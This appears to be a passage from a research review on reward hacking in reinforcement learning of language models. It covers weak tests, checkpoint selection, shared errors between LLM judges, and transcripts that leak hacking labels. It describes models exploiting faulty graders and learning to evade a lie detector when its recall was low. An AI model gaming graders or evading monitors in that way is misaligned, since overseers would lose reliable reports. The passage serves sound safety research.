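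Zhang fixed the main question and the criterion in advance. Weak tests would count as harmless if they lowered the score on 292 held-out problems by less than 1.5 percentage points. The models trained with stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), and the one-sided upper bound of 0.75 was well within the margin. The models trained with weak tests had collected 8.37 points more reward during training, so anyone looking only at training reward would have inferred a large difference in ability.

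A second preregistered test showed where the faulty rewards occurred. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model and marked the problems on which the original tests accepted at least one wrong solution. During training, 45.9% of rewarded solutions to the marked problems failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% for the other problems. The difference was 43.8 percentage points (90% interval 43.05 to 44.57). In two other model families, it was 45.6 and 34.4 points.

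A program that fails the stronger tests isn't always wrong, because those tests have errors too. Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 such solutions from the first model and confirmed 47.57% as wrong (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5%). The share had been 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as the audit found more faults in the tests. Zhang labels this analysis exploratory and also published two preliminary checks that had failed.

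The weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes that the models already made, rather than teaching them new ones. Zhang used the untrained models as a control, drawing new samples from them and keeping only those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these samples as after training. Someone studying a detector could copy this design by giving one set of runs the real verdicts and the other the shuffled ones, and by deciding in advance how large a difference in true hacking would count.

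The bound applies to small models and short training. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment, with five seeds, could not reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Longer runs of 800 steps in two model families showed no growth in the faulty rewards, but in one family the test would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. The two test suites also differ in more than strictness, since they have no test in common on 313 of 378 problems. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing one suite with the other, not of adding tests to the original.

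## Leakage through tuning, choice of runs and shared graders

Researchers also use a detector's outputs outside the training updates, to choose a learning rate, a penalty size, a prompt or a checkpoint, and sometimes to decide which tasks to study. If the final grader makes the same mistakes as the detector, its scores will appear to confirm those choices.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Suppose a team trains ten models that all hack in 10% of rollouts, and measures each one on 100 rollouts. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 5.7% on average. With 50 models, it will be about 3.9%. If the team picks the model with the lowest measured rate and reports that rate, it will be reporting an improvement that doesn't exist.

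Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. Their remedy, SIREN, starts with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a set of test problems not used in the search. It repeatedly splits those problems in two, uses one part to weight the candidates, and measures performance on the other.

Testing on new problems removes the effect of luck. But if one of the ten models has switched to a hack that the detector misses, its measured hacking rate will be low on those problems too.

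*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing a checkpoint this way can systematically favour a worse model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of three stronger models graded answers for evaluation only.

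When the training grader was GPT-4o-mini, its scores peaked at or near the final checkpoint, but the panel's scores peaked in the middle of training. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the medical model scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer who chose a checkpoint by the training grader's scores would have kept one of the last. With a more accurate training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the model was still improving at the end of training.

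Using the panel's scores to choose the checkpoint could have given a better one, but the panel's score for that checkpoint would then no longer be an independent measurement. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, and measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Four runs are not many, but a signal like this lets a team choose a checkpoint while keeping its final grader's scores independent.

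### GRAFT's settings and a selection exercise

On the arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues tuned learning rates using the training reward and the rate of flagged hacks, both of which a developer could observe. In the six small tasks, they tried penalties of 2, 5 and 10 points and kept the one with the highest reward minus flag rate for each task. They didn't use ground truth to make these choices, so GRAFT's low rate of unflagged hacks can't come from a learning rate picked to suppress them. Inoculation prompting had no learning-rate search of its own, which may have put it at a disadvantage, although they reported only the strongest of several prompts.

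They also worked out which model a hypothetical developer would ship after comparing the finished runs on the arithmetic task. The developer knows only about trivial tests and scores each model by its training reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks. Among the baselines, the highest-scoring model was trained with a penalty and hacked in 28% of rollouts.

The scoring rule explains the choice. If a rollout that passes its own test earns 1 point, an honest solution and an unflagged hack each add 1 to the total, and a flagged hack subtracts 1. On problems that a model can't solve, an unflagged hack scores better than an honest failure. The developer's choice favours the same behaviour that a penalty reinforces, even though no gradient passes through that choice. The exercise leaves out the GRAFT models, so it doesn't show whether the developer would have preferred one of them.

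Ground truth did influence the choice of tasks, because Ward and colleagues adjusted the six small tasks until penalties failed to suppress unflagged hacks. Their results show that GRAFT can succeed where penalties fail, but not how much a developer would gain from using it on a task that wasn't selected this way. Suppose penalties fail on 6 of 60 plausible tasks. A study of those six would show GRAFT suppressing more hacking than penalties on all of them. On the other 54, a penalty would also work, and it might leave the model better at the intended task, as it often did in these experiments.

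### Selecting models by a test and training against it

In MacDermott's example from the first section, 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned model, and its test is right 90% of the time. Let A mean that a model is aligned and T that it passes. If the team only selects finished models, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(T \mid A)\,P(A) + P(T \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

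Only 18% of models pass, so the team needs between five and six training runs on average to get one.

MacDermott's figure of 10% for training against the test assumes that training teaches misaligned models to pass and makes no additional models aligned. Both strategies fit the same formula in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

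Selection multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 9, giving even odds. Under MacDermott's assumption, training against the test reduces the multiplier to 1 and does not change the starting odds.

One objection is that training ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance, because the earlier failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures, a model that passes has about a 1% chance. A team that retries until a model passes will eventually get one in either case, so its overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is back to 10%. Selection therefore helps only if some of the ideas work and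 others don't.

Another objection, which MacDermott concedes, is overfitting. If the search for better ideas raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50% without increasing the number of aligned models, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 17%.

According to a published reply, there is no sharp divide between training against a test and using it to select models. Training against a test can make it less informative and still produce more aligned models. If it made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, it would beat selection. The reply also argues that a misaligned model that fails the test won't necessarily learn to evade it, even if its parameters are almost the same as those of a model that passes. If the task reward strongly favours the failing version, a small penalty might not move it. A company using selection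 may also be unwilling to discard five expensive models to get one that passes.

The comparison depends mainly on how much training against the test increases the share of models that are really aligned. For reward hacking, this varies with the detector. On the run_tests() task, the pessimistic assumption was wrong, because a penalty based on ground truth nearly eliminated hacking. The assumption was closer to the truth on the arithmetic task, where the detector missed two hack modes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a similar contrast in experiments by the research group FAR, which trained models by reinforcement learning against a lie detector. When the detector's recall was below about 70%, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time, but they lied less than 25% of the time when recall was above about 80%.

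The argument about selection depends mainly on two premises, that the attempts differ in whether they work and that the search doesn't make misaligned models better at passing. Both premises may be false when a researcher tunes a single method on one task, as in most of the experiments described so far. The candidates differ only in a few settings, and the researcher often chooses the next one after seeing the last score.

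### Graders that make the same mistakes

A separate grader for the final report helps only if it catches what the detector missed. If the two graders are wrong at rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the second grader repeats a mistake of the first with probability

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e_2 + \rho\sqrt{\frac{e_2(1-e_2)(1-e_1)}{e_1}}$$

With independent errors, this is just e₂.

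*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by asking judge models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies made little difference, as the average correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges.

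Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight ones, at 0.07. But the small judges were right only about 66% of the time. Based on averages for the whole set of judges, a small judge would repeat about 43% of a leading judge's mistakes, and another leading judge would repeat about 50%. The small judge is therefore slightly more likely to catch a given mistake, but it makes many more of its own. Adding a second judge trained from the same base model also helps little. Two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from one Qwen model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

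A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.21 and was therefore worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two. The judges had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

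Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. But a test on pairs of responses also gave about two effective votes.

Unlike those two studies, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) is about detecting hacks, although it measures agreement between judges and not shared errors. Its three best judges gave the same verdict on 90.9% of transcripts. Repeated runs of a single model agreed on 90.1%, so switching models changed the verdicts about as little as rerunning the same one. In one kind of missed hack, the user in the transcript had accepted the solution, and the judge treated this as a sign that nothing was wrong. If a second judge does the same, it will miss the hack too.

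A judge can also share mistakes with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider or family, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. Changing the type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. Some of these shared errors may come from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters rather than from the judges.

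Graders can also share instructions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the panel used the same rubrics as the training grader. Even when the training grader was strong, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A stronger grader using the same rubric could not have revealed this.

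The weak and strong training graders also made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements. These counts include only credits that all three panel members rejected, so they leave out any mistake that even one panel member shared.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge more cautiously. Every 20 training steps, it grades the model's responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and checks whether the gap between the two scores is growing. A constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. But if the model learns to exploit a weakness that both judges have, both scores rise and the gap doesn't grow.

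A developer with several detectors can train against some and keep others for evaluation, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. For probes, it suggests training against a fixed probe and fitting a new one afterwards. The developer can check whether the detectors are independent by training against one and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining hacks. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared judges, and the judges kept out of training lost almost as much accuracy as the one used in it.

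### Transcripts that give the label away

A grader can also look accurate because the test data contains the answer. In their original form, the hacking transcripts in *Terminal Wrench* still contain the prompt that told the agents to hack. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found that a classifier based only on which words appeared in the first two actions could separate hacking from honest transcripts with an AUC of about 0.97. They excluded the original hacking transcripts from training and testing.

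The dataset also has a sanitised version, in which a language model rewrote the agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking. Belenky and colleagues found that the agent still mentioned its assignment in 1,246 of this version's 3,632 transcripts (34%), for example by calling itself an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". They also dropped these transcripts, and did not split transcripts of the same task between the training and test data.

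Such remarks strongly affect judges' scores. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to transcripts in which the agent had been told to hack but had not earned a reward by hacking. The median was 0.05 for agents that had never been told to hack. Some of the first group may have tried to hack and failed, but the gap suggests that the scores largely reflected talk about the assignment. Even in the cleaned data, a detector could learn to recognise the sanitising model's style, because that model rewrote the hacking transcripts but apparently not the honest ones.

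This bears on Ward and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-32B. They removed the hacking prompt from the *Terminal Wrench* transcripts, but the agents' own messages may still have mentioned the assignment. If so, labelled and unlabelled hacks shared a conspicuous feature, which would have made it easier for the quarantine adapter to absorb both. These mentions might also help explain why GRAFT had a clear advantage only when the final test used the hacking prompt, which describes the same role. Repeating the experiment with these mentions removed would show whether they mattered.

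On the cleaned data, Belenky and colleagues' own detector, a small network with a probe on top, had an AUC of 0.947, close to the 0.951 of the GPT-5.4 judge. They conclude that the two respond to the same signal, because deleting the actions most important to the small network also lowered the judge's AUC slightly. Deleting two such actions lowered it to 0.930, compared with 0.949 for two random ones. With five deletions, there was no difference between important and random actions.

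### A record of who saw the verdicts

Readers can judge this kind of leakage only if a study reports how its authors used the verdicts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, already asks how the evaluators separated the data for pilots, tuning, evaluation and final holdout tests, and whether the graders were blind to the condition they were grading. A study that trains with a detector could add a short table of verdicts. Here is a partial one for GRAFT, compiled from the details that Ward and colleagues give:

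| Verdicts or scores | Who or what used them | When | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for trivial tests | Training program | Every step | Which adapters a rollout updated |
| Training reward and flag rate, arithmetic task | Researchers | Tuning | Learning rates |
| Training reward and flag rate, six small tasks | Researchers | Tuning | Size of the penalty in the baseline |
| Flagged and unflagged hack rates without GRAFT | Researchers | Design of the six small tasks | The hacks and the detector's blind spots |
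| Labels on 19 known hacks and 150 other transcripts | Researchers | Calibration of the final judge | The judge's prompt for Qwen3-32B |

A full record would also include the number of alternatives considered for each choice and the runs that the researchers abandoned. If they change the method after seeing the final results and run it again, the new run needs its own row, because the target grader's verdicts have then influenced the method.
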